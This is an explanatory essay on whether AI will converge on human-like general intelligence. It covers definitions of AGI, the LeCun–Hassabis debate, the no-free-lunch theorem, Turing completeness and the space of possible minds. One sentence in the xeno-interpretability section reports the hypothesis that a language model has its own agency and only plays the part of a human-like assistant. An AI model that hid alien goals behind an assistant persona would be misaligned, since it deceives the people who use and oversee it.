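# Will AI converge on human-like general intelligence?

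## What would it mean for AI to converge on human-like general intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do mental tasks such as reading, planning, proving theorems and recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of these tasks. Developers build or train specialist systems, by contrast, for one domain, such as chess or the structure of proteins. Most definitions of AGI use human ability as the standard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, describing AGI as a system that could do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do".

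Many researchers treat the human mind as the endpoint of AI development. Others think it is a poor template because human intelligence may not be general at all, may be one of many possible kinds, and is not understood well enough to copy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has publicly argued the first point against Demis Hassabis. The two camps are often arguing about different claims, because "converging on human intelligence" can mean several things.

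### Three claims about convergence

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes human-level AI from human-like AI. A human-level system matches or exceeds human accuracy, by whatever method. A human-like system makes errors similar to people's, is unsure about similar things, and varies in its responses roughly as a population of people would. A program that solves mathematics problems correctly by a route no person would take is human-level but not human-like, while one that scores lower but makes mistakes where people do may be the reverse.

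The idea of convergence splits into three claims. Convergence in breadth is the claim that AI will come to cover every cognitive task humans can do. Convergence in profile is the claim that AI's relative strengths and weaknesses will come to match ours. A system's capability profile is its levels of ability across many kinds of task, and researchers call it jagged if it rises far above human level on some tasks and drops far below it on others that people find similar. Convergence in mechanism is the claim that AI's internal representations and processes will come to match those of human minds.

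Chess shows that a machine can outperform people at one task with no breadth and a method quite unlike theirs. In 1973 Allen Newell, a psychologist and computer scientist, listed the abilities people use to play the game: reasoning, search, perception, memory, planning and several kinds of learning. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) recalls the list and the assumption behind it, that a machine would need those same general abilities to play well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without that range of abilities. It used tree search, which meant generating its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies and so on, scoring the positions at the far end, and choosing the move that led to the best position it could reach against the opponent's strongest replies. Chollet's explanation is that people who optimise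 for a single measure of success tend to take every shortcut that satisfies it.

There are other ways for one of these claims to be true while another is false. A machine that could do every task a person can do, and could also multiply thousand-digit numbers instantly, would have our breadth but a very different profile. The philosopher Ned Block argued that a system could produce human-like outputs without genuine cognitive processing, so a matching profile would not establish a matching mechanism. And an image classifier whose internal activity closely resembled that of the visual cortex could still only classify images.

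Ying and colleagues describe where two systems are alike using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one can understand any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers which problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the representations and processes it uses to solve the problem, and the implementational level covers the physical material that carries them out. In chess, Deep Blue and Kasparov are alike at the computational level, since both turn a position into a strong move, but they differ at the other two.

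Ying and colleagues place comparisons of behaviour closest to the computational level, because such comparisons relate inputs to outputs without specifying how a system gets from one to the other. Evidence about breadth and profile is mostly behavioural. Convergence in mechanism belongs to the algorithmic level, where researchers study representational alignment, the degree to which two systems agree on which inputs are similar and which are different. None of the three claims requires silicon to resemble neurons. Hardware may still affect the profile. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, expect differences in speed, connectivity and ease of copying to give machines different strengths from ours, even machines that behave much as we do.

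The phrase "human-level" is also ambiguous. It can mean the level at which AI progress levels off, or one that AI passes and then exceeds. Chess engines have passed it; Goldfeder and colleagues observe that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever. Chollet sees no reason in principle to treat human learning efficiency as an upper bound. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for what lies beyond the human level is superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest"; *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes this in a sample of such definitions. Korteling and colleagues doubt that there will be a clear moment when AI and humans are equal. If abilities grow at different rates, a machine that matches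 people at the last skill where they lead will already be far better than them at many others. That would be compatible with convergence in breadth but would count heavily against convergence in profile.

### Four definitions of the target

Goldfeder and colleagues find no consensus on what AGI means. They sort definitions by whether a system must do tasks or learn them, and by whether those tasks are all possible tasks, all human tasks, or only the tasks that matter.

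Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the widest choice of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then turn the phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The agent, π, is anything that takes its history of observations, actions and rewards and returns the next action. Each μ is an environment, which responds to every action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments with computable rules and a total reward that never exceeds 1, and Σ adds up a term for each of them. V is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The weight 2 to the power −K(μ) halves with every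 extra bit, so an environment with a ten-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a twenty-bit description. The weighted total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

Deep Blue scores badly on this measure. It earns a very high reward in chess but little anywhere else, so its total is lower than that of a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action earned reward after which observation. The measure also gives humans no special place, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it non-anthropocentric. Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that humans would not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is devoted to the human sense organs.

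A measure this general can only be approximated in practice, because nobody can compute K exactly. The weights are also disputable. They express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to the razor. The objection has some force, because different weights could change how the same agents rank.

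Chollet abandons the absolute scale and defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. This is how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, relative to the knowledge it started with (its priors), the practice it had (its experience) and how much the tasks differed from anything it had met before (generalisation difficulty). If two systems have the same priors and get the same practice on tasks that neither could prepare for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The definition adjusts for these factors because a system trained on enough data can become skilled without becoming flexible. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

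Chollet argues that general intelligence has to be assessed over the human range of tasks, because that is the only range anyone can meaningfully assess at present. His ARC-AGI benchmarks therefore use puzzles that assume only the knowledge he thinks people are born with, about objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and simple geometry.

Two further definitions are based on performance alone. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) say an AGI must match or exceed a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", which they divide into ten domains taken from the study of human test scores. They base their definition on humans because they know of no other example of general intelligence.

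| Definition | Do or learn? | Range of tasks | Part that humans play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Do | Every computable environment with bounded reward | None |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | Learn | Tasks relevant to humans | Set the range of tasks, the starting knowledge and the comparison |
| Economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Do | Most work of economic value | Set the level to beat |
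| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Do | Abilities that human cognitive tests cover | Supply the tests and the level to match |

Three of the four definitions use humans as the standard, but none requires a system to share our pattern of strengths or to work as our minds do. Chollet comes closest, since he also recommends that developers build the assumptions humans are born with into their systems. Even if a machine met any of these definitions, we would not know whether it had converged with human intelligence in profile or in mechanism.

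The choice of definition also determines how near AGI seems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a performance-based definition can be so loose that existing systems meet it, while one tied to Chollet's puzzles can be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one type of puzzle. This latitude leaves room for announcements like the one OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made in September 2026, when he declared that the "AGI era" had arrived (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, 2026).

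### How developers make and test current models

The systems behind such announcements are mostly large language models. These are neural networks, which consist of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train them in two main stages. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next fragment, and a learning procedure then adjusts the connections slightly to make the actual next fragment more probable. This is repeated over an enormous body of data, most of it made by people, so the model comes to resemble what people produce. It learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and many human mistakes. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or a rating determines the reward, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to the rewarded attempts. This stage favours results, whether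 or not a person would reach them the same way. If the task is to write a program that passes certain tests, a solution no human programmer would think of receives the same reward as a familiar one.

Researchers track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks compare each answer with a single correct label and report the share that match. A high score can show that a model is human-level at the task, but it is weak evidence that the model is human-like, because the labels may not reflect what people would answer. Ying and colleagues took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks of common sense, moral judgement and social understanding, and gave them to 117 people. On average, participants agreed with the official label 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, when guessing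 would give 50%. A model with a perfect score on that benchmark would answer quite differently from most people. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, and they do not apply this criticism to fields such as theorem proving, where a correct answer exists and copying human errors would be undesirable.

### How human-level intelligence became the aim

Researchers have aimed to build human-like intelligence since AI began. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name, on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) trace the same aim from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person, to a 1961 report by Allen Newell and Herbert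 Simon whose title describes a program that "simulates human thought". They attribute the aim to the challenge itself, the hope of learning how people think, the demand for machines to do work that humans find dangerous or dull, and, they suspect, a wish for company in the universe.

In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote that a machine with true human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid for. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a similar standard. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, the term AGI spread through the work of Legg and Ben Goertzel. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that OpenAI has lately given the term less prominence, though the policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June still names AGI that benefits all of humanity as the company's mission.

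Some researchers never accepted replicating human intelligence as the goal of AI. Rodney Brooks, who worked on robots that act in a physical environment, proposed other goals for the field in 1991, and the philosopher Blay Whitby argued against replication in 2003. Dietrich and colleagues also reject the goal. They point out that humans are not in short supply and that it is not clear humans have general intelligence, so replicating them might not even be a step toward AGI. They would rather have machines that make up for human weaknesses.

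People who expect convergence can argue, above all, that today's models learn from the record of human thought and that developers then give them human work to do. But developers reward results, and the hardware is free of the brain's limits, so doubters can reply that nothing in this process keeps a system at the human level or makes it use human methods.

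## Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. Both relied on mathematical arguments that prove less than they first seem to.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun argued on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 15 December 2025) that there is no such thing as general intelligence, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports. People use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but in his view human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". He said "We suck" at chess, for example, because the brain is too slow and has too little memory for much tree search, the method that Deep Blue used. In an earlier talk in Paris, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he called AGI a misnomer for the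 same reason and said that Meta, where he then worked, preferred "Advanced Machine Intelligence".

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's term for ability across every computable environment. Hassabis claimed that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, but not that the brain has universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. He also drew a different lesson from chess, arguing that although Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly, people invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

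LeCun's answer concerns efficiency. In a February 2026 paper (Goldfeder et al.) responding to Hassabis and to Elon Musk, who had sided with Hassabis, LeCun and three co-authors argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because the brain has finite memory, time and attention. They say this would be true even if the brain could in principle compute anything, which they consider far from obvious. In their view, we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots.

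Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two claims people make when they call humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, move around, reason abstractly and understand what they see. The second is that humans can specialise in any given task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues think both claims are circular, because they define generality by what humans do and then present humans as the model of it. They reply to the first that an ordinary adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. They reply to the second that even Carlsen, who represents the limit of human adaptation to chess, loses to programs, so he is good at the game only by human standards. Evolution gave us the abilities we needed to survive in the physical world, and they argue that we adapt poorly outside that range.

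The Carlsen example shows that the best human can be far from the best possible player of a game with clear rules and plenty of structure. It is weaker evidence that human intelligence is narrow. A decathlete who loses the 100 metres to a sprinter is still a good all-round athlete, and Carlsen's defeats count against human generality only if a general intelligence must be the best at everything it does. To show that people are specialised in an absolute sense, LeCun's side needs an argument about the whole range of possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues offer two, one about learning and one about the number of possible functions.

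### The no-free-lunch theorem

The argument about learning rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s. Goldfeder and colleagues summarise them as showing that no single learning method works best for every problem. They infer that AGI is an impossible goal if it is defined as covering everything computable.

A small case shows how the theorem works. A forager finds three mushrooms, each either edible or poisonous. She knows whether the first two are edible and has to guess the third. There are eight ways to label the three mushrooms. The table compares two rules: guess that the third mushroom is like the second, or guess that it is the opposite.

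| First (known) | Second (known) | Third (unknown) | "Same as the second" | "Opposite of the second" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible | Edible | Edible | Right | Wrong |
| Edible | Edible | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Edible | Poisonous | Edible | Wrong | Right |
| Edible | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Edible | Edible | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Edible | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
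| Poisonous | Poisonous | Edible | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Right | Wrong |

Each rule is right in four of the eight cases, and a cleverer rule would do no better. Whatever the forager knows about the first two mushrooms, exactly two of the eight cases fit it. The third mushroom is edible in one and poisonous in the other, so any guess is right once and wrong once. More experience would not help, because if she knew the labels of 999 mushrooms and had to guess the thousandth, two equally weighted cases would still fit whatever she had seen.

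David Wolpert proved in 1996 that every learner gets an average of 50% of unseen examples right across all possible yes/no problems. In a later version that doesn't average over problems, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David showed that for every learner, there is some task that it will probably do badly and another learner will do perfectly.

These theorems apply to brains as much as to computers. But Wolpert's average gives every labelling the same weight, as if a separate coin toss decided each mushroom's label. Nobody could learn from experience in such a world. Real mushrooms of the same species are usually alike, so a forager who assumes this will do much better than chance.

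Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this reply precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, using Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure from Legg and Hutter's formula. If every possible labelling is equally likely, almost all of them have close to the maximum complexity, so no program that produces the labels is much shorter than a list of them. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are different because their labels follow patterns that a short program can capture.

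Goldblum and colleagues tested this by using trained models to compress the labels of real datasets. A million yes/no labels take up a million bits. If a model gives the true label a probability of 90% every time, a standard coding scheme can store the same labels in about 152,000 bits, plus the length of the model itself. A total well below a million bits means that the labels had a pattern. The researchers greatly compressed the labels for most of the tables of data they tried and for two standard collections of photographs. For the photographs, they could reject the idea that the labels were random with extremely high confidence.

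Different fields seem to have enough patterns in common that a learner designed for one can work in another. Goldblum and colleagues took a convolutional network, which is designed for images and assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, and trained it on tables about subjects such as online clicks and airline delays. They turned each column into a pixel. The assumption about neighbours was useless for this data, but the network still predicted well. They attribute nearly all of its success to a preference for simple solutions, which suits data from many fields.

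They found the same preference in GPT-3, an early large language model. They used short arithmetic formulas to generate number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each one. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for the sequence. Even untrained copies of an older model, GPT-2, with their connections set at random, favoured simple repeating sequences, so training data cannot be the only source of the preference.

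A general system could also choose a different method for each problem, and making that choice does not require a human expert. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that a program could select the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples. With a probability above 99%, the selected model's error rate on those examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error rate on new ones.

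The experiments used small or early models, and a simple pattern is not always learnable. A good cipher is a short program, but nobody without the key can distinguish its output from noise. Still, the reply is enough to answer the theorem. Hassabis was right to concede that a learner needs some assumptions about its problems, but the same assumptions can work for a very wide range of problems. The theorem does not establish how wide that range is for humans.

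### Counting the functions a brain could compute

The second argument is that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions, because there are so many. A short calculation confirms this.

A function here is a rule that answers yes or no for every combination of yes/no inputs. With two inputs there are four combinations, and a rule can answer each of them either way, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the number of functions is 2 raised to that power. For only 50 inputs, the number of combinations is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and the number of functions is

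$$2^{2^{50}} \approx 2^{1.1 \times 10^{15}}$$

Suppose that a brain can store 10¹⁵ bits. It then has 2 to the power 10¹⁵ possible states, so it can represent at most that many different functions. This means it can represent at most one in N of all 50-input functions, where N is a number with about 38 trillion digits. The exact storage estimate hardly matters, because a brain with a thousand times as much storage would face the same problem at 60 inputs. LeCun has made a similar argument using the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres for each eye. If each fibre is either on or off, the number of possible functions of one eye's signal to the brain is 2 to the power 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

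The arithmetic is correct, but it applies equally to every physical device. A data centre with 10¹⁸ bits of storage can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions of 60 inputs. The argument therefore gives no reason to call humans more specialised than a machine or any other possible intelligence.

It also treats all functions as equally important, though hardly any of them could be useful. One useful function of 50 yes-or-no inputs is parity, which outputs yes when an odd number of the inputs are yes. Its full table has more than a quadrillion rows, but the rule fits in a sentence and a child could apply it. Few other functions can be shortened this way. By a bound that Goldblum and colleagues give, at most one in 2⁹⁹ functions of 50 inputs (about one in 6 × 10²⁹) has a description even 100 bits shorter than its full table. The rest are in effect lists of a quadrillion coin tosses. No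 entry helps anyone predict another, so a brain loses nothing useful by being unable to hold such a table.

LeCun could answer that we would say this about any pattern we couldn't perceive. He has compared our situation to what we know about a gas. We can measure its temperature and pressure, but these capture very little of the information about where each molecule is and how it is moving. We treat the rest as random and call it heat, but it might have structure that our minds are not built to detect.

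LeCun has also described a thought experiment that supports his view better than the counting argument. In it, someone cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects its fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information still reaches the brain, and one fixed rule would restore the picture. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to others close by, which works because neighbouring signals normally come from neighbouring points in the scene. If he is right, the human brain cannot learn to unscramble the picture well, even though the problem has plenty of structure, while a learner without our fixed wiring might.

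Nobody has run this experiment, but chess gives some evidence of the same kind, since programs exploit the game's structure much better than people do. These cases suggest that some useful, patterned problems are beyond us or nearly so. They do not show what share of such problems we can handle, and no one has a way to count them.

### What Turing completeness gives a brain

Hassabis defended human generality by comparing brains to Turing machines. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a finite list of rules. With the right rules, it can carry out any calculation that any computer can. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any calculation that a Turing machine can. A patient person with a pencil and endless paper would be Turing-complete, because she could follow any machine's rules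 by hand.

A person who can follow any set of rules can in principle do any task for which a program exists, including beating Magnus Carlsen at chess. Many devices lack this kind of generality. An adding machine can only add, however much time and paper it has.

But at one step per second, she would need about 32 years to do what a chip running a billion steps per second does in one second. In a game of chess, she would run out of time before making a move. LeCun's point about efficiency is strongest here, because a mind that needs decades for a decision due in minutes cannot do the task in any useful sense.

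A Turing machine has endless paper, but a brain on its own has a fixed amount of memory, as does any real computer. Hassabis therefore called brains and current AI models only approximate Turing machines. Transformers, the network design behind most large language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input and can take in only a limited length of text. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that transformers are not Turing-complete, even when they write out their intermediate steps.

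Following a program is also different from discovering one. Hassabis said that a general system could *learn* anything computable if it had enough data, but some functions can only be learned by seeing the answer for every possible input. For a patternless function of 50 binary inputs, that would take about 36 million years at one combination per second.

Turing completeness is also too common to explain what is special about humans. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would be Turing complete, yet nobody would call it a general intelligence. It could run any program, but people would have to write the programs.

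Hassabis's argument from chess and the 747 is better, because it rests on what people have done. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans have an incredible ability to adapt and specialise "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address", but it is hard to see how designing an airliner falls within that range. Engineers probably do it by reusing older abilities, such as spatial reasoning, language and skill with their hands. Goldfeder and colleagues could cite this in reply, but reusing old abilities for new purposes is how one would expect any finite mind to become general.

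People also extend those abilities with writing, tools and culture. Writing makes up for poor memory. Very few people could multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their heads, but on paper the task becomes 400 single-digit multiplications and some addition, which a child can do. Instruments turn signals we cannot sense into ones we can. Sonar, for example, lets people navigate by echoes, although Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something many animals do and we do not. And because people can teach and record what they learn, each generation starts with the discoveries of the last and can build things, such as the 747, that no individual could have invented from nothing.

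Whether all this counts as human intelligence depends on where one draws the boundary. People wrote the program that beats Carlsen, so a person with a computer can play superb chess, though without one they play badly by the standards of machines. Comparisons with AI should draw the same boundary for both. It would be unfair to compare a model that can run programs and search the internet with a person who has only a pencil.

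Tools have limits too. Someone has to discover the method or build the instrument first, and the work has to be finished in the time available. When no one knows how to divide a problem into small steps, the limits of the unaided brain still apply.

### Moravec's paradox and the limits of human reasoning

People are poor judges of which tasks are difficult. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often very hard for machines, while some tasks people find hard, such as chess and calculus, are much easier for machines. LeCun uses it to argue that human abilities are specialised. In the podcast he pointed out that computers could do calculus decades ago but robots still cannot do what any cat can do. According to The Information Bottleneck, he thinks the hardest problem in AI is matching a dog's intelligence.

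LeCun also said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that large language models have succeeded because "language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). They can pass the bar exam and write code, but we still do not have household robots or cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

Korteling and colleagues attribute the paradox to evolution. Natural selection has worked on the brain's systems for perception and movement for many millions of years, and they are now so good that we do not notice how much they do. When someone ties a shoelace, many millions of signals pass between the brain and the muscles, tendons, eyes and organs of balance, with no conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is probably less than 100,000 years old, and it relies on neural machinery that evolved for other purposes. We find calculation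 hard because our brains are badly suited to it, so we can infer little from our difficulty about how hard it is for a computer.

The evolutionary explanation is plausible but does not fit every case. Language is also recent by evolutionary standards, yet computers played world-class chess decades before they could hold a reasonable conversation. Language became easy for them only once developers had very large networks and enormous amounts of text to train them on. How hard a task is for a machine evidently depends on the available methods and data as well as on the task's evolutionary age. Robots may have lagged partly because nobody has a record of physical skill comparable to the internet's record of language.

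Korteling and colleagues also list several limits of human reasoning. Working memory, the information a person can hold and use at once, is very small, and they cite an estimate that it handles 10 to 50 bits per second. Reading and arithmetic usually take full attention, so people cannot do two such tasks at once. People also forget facts and intellectual skills much faster than physical skills. Humans are highly intelligent compared with other animals, but they suggest that we might rank quite low on a scale from zero to the most intelligence that physics allows.

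Human reasoning is also prone to systematic errors, or cognitive biases, and researchers have described more than 200 of them. People give too much weight to the first information they receive (anchoring), judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and look for evidence that supports what they already believe (confirmation bias). Korteling and colleagues trace many of these errors to the way neurons work. In lateral inhibition, for example, active neurons suppress their neighbours, which exaggerates differences between signals. This helps perception but can distort reasoning that requires weighing each piece of evidence properly.

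They attribute other biases to habits that helped small groups of hunter-gatherers survive but now lead to mistakes, such as favouring one's own group or copying others. Because the causes are so deep, they doubt that training can do much to remove the biases. The link from neural circuits to particular mistakes in judgement is indirect, and some of these explanations may be wrong. But the errors appear in much the same form across many kinds of decision.

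These limits support LeCun's view that human reasoning is inefficient and shaped by our past, but they do not show that it is confined to a narrow range of subjects. Korteling and colleagues accept that biased thinking often gives acceptable results in everyday life, especially when time is short. People have also found ways around their weaknesses. They judge probabilities badly by intuition, but they invented probability theory, and a person who works through its rules on paper can get the right answer.

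### In what sense are humans general?

If "general" means good at every computable problem, nothing that could exist in a finite universe is general, including humans. Hassabis never claimed that humans are general in this sense. If it means Turing-complete, a person with enough paper is general, but so is a primitive computer with enough memory.

Human intelligence is still general in a more modest sense that neither objection rules out. People can learn a very wide range of useful tasks, including many that played no part in their evolution, and they can extend that range with tools and other people's knowledge. This kind of generality comes in degrees. Humans have more of it than any other animal, but there is no reason to think they have the most possible. Goldfeder and colleagues accept most of these facts but object to the word "general", and they propose a different goal for AI called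 Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Hassabis makes the stronger case about the range of tasks humans can learn, and LeCun about how well humans perform them.

Whether human intelligence counts as "general" matters little for whether AI will match its breadth. If humans are specialised, AI has fewer tasks to cover. Neither the no-free-lunch theorem nor the counting argument rules this out, because human brains are also finite and already do these tasks. The greater difficulty is that people keep adding to the list of tasks. Kahn reports that Hassabis said in Davos that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. A system that could master every existing game but never invent a good one would not meet that standard.

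AI seems much less likely to develop a human-like profile of strengths and weaknesses if LeCun is right about where ours comes from. We are good at perception and movement because of a long evolutionary history that machines do not share. We are bad at searching through chess positions because our memory is small and our thinking is slow, and developers have no reason to build those limits into a machine meant to play well. Some human weaknesses could still appear in AI for other reasons, but the tasks themselves do not require them.

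The dispute matters less for convergence in mechanism. Any successful learner needs assumptions that suit the world, and Goldblum and colleagues found a preference for simplicity in networks of quite different designs. If brains have the same preference, they might arrive at some of the same solutions as artificial networks. But a problem can have several simple solutions, so researchers would have to look inside both brains and networks to find out whether they settle on the same one.

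## How different from ours could an intelligence be?

If a problem has several solutions, two minds that solve it may have little else in common. Some writers conclude that human minds are a tiny sample of possible minds.

### The space of possible minds

In "The structure of the space of possible minds" (1984), whose main claims Ball (2022) quotes in *The Book of Minds*, the computer scientist Aaron Sloman wanted researchers to stop looking for a single boundary between things with minds and things without. Adults differ from infants, chimpanzees differ from dogs and mice, and two identical computers differ if they run different programs. He proposed describing minds by what they can and cannot do, including internal acts such as recognising a face, and then explaining what gives each mind its abilities. He expected a space with many dimensions, many extremes and many gaps. Such a space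 has no single scale along which a machine would progress to the human level.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the idea more precise in a 2008 essay. He pictured all human minds as a small dot within the much larger region of minds in general. The dot is small because members of one sexually reproducing species share a brain design and cannot differ very much. Yudkowsky considered only minds that could be specified in a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes) or less. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion strings of that length, a number with about 300 billion digits. He argued that any claim about all such minds has that many chances to be false, and any claim that at least one of them has some property has that many chances to be true.

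The count is weak evidence that minds could differ greatly, because nearly all of those strings are noise, just as nearly all functions of 50 inputs are patternless lists. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and proves that there are infinitely many, but this is easy to prove when two copies of a program that differ in one stored number count as two minds. Some claims also hold for every mind that anyone could build, such as that its memory is finite. Yudkowsky himself concluded only that people should stop generalising about what "AIs" will do and instead reason from how a particular system works.

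In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) uses Sloman's phrase to cover the minds that evolved on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. His 2016 essay, "Conscious exotica", compared minds by how human-like their behaviour is and by their capacity for consciousness. The exotica are beings that would be conscious but extremely unlike us. The essay is mainly about consciousness, but it relies on the same picture of a large space with humans in one corner.

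The argument has three premises. Minds can differ in many separate respects. Human minds cover little of that range, because they share a body plan and an evolutionary history. AI developers do not have to follow that history. If all three are true, an AI could be highly intelligent without being human-like, and we could infer little about how a system thinks just from knowing that it is intelligent.

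*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that "different" can mean several things here too. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls advanced AI an "alien mind" because it is produced by a process unlike biology and because its strengths can't be compared with ours on a single scale. Other researchers worry that an AI's goals could be alien. On one hypothesis, a language model has its own agency and only plays the part of a human-like assistant. An AI might also propose scientific ideas that no human community was likely to reach but that scientists could understand once they saw them.

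Pierucci and colleagues suggest a more extreme possibility, that a model may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. They argue for this partly with another counting argument. One could list all finite descriptions, but no list could hold every way of dividing an infinite set of internal states into two groups, so some divisions have no description. A real network has finitely many states, so the argument applies strictly only to an idealised one. They also accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use such distinctions. An experimenter might find a xeno-representation, switch it on and off, and measure its effects without being able to say what it means.

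### Crows, apes and the cortex

Animals have the only non-human minds that people did not design. AISB (2026), a British society for AI research, published the synopsis of a talk whose speaker argues against using the human mind as the standard for all others. The speaker says this habit encourages people both to see AI as human and to see human thought as merely mechanical.

The best-studied comparison is between apes and corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens and jays. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 300 million years (Güntürkün and Bugnyar, 2016, *Cognition without Cortex*). In mammals, the neocortex, a sheet of cells that usually has six layers, covers most of the forebrain. Birds have large clumps of cells there, with no obvious layers. Biologists used to think that higher cognition needed a cortex and that birds were therefore incapable of it.

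Experiments on corvids overturned that view. *The Mentality of Crows* (Emery and Clayton, 2004) describes Betty, a New Caledonian crow who bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. She could also choose a tool of the right length or width from a set. Emery and Clayton took the hook as evidence that she had some grasp of mechanical cause and effect. That reading is now doubtful, because Christian Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend the twigs they make into tools. Betty may have applied a habit of her species to a new material.

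The evidence on memory is stronger. Western scrub jays hide food and recover it later, and they will not eat food that has rotted. When experimenters let them hide both perishable and lasting food, the jays went for the perishable food after a short delay and searched only for the lasting food after a long one. In another test, the birds hid crickets and peanuts and only afterwards learned that crickets rot faster than they had expected. They switched to the peanuts. Emery and Clayton infer that a jay remembers what it hid, where and how long ago, and can combine that memory with later information.

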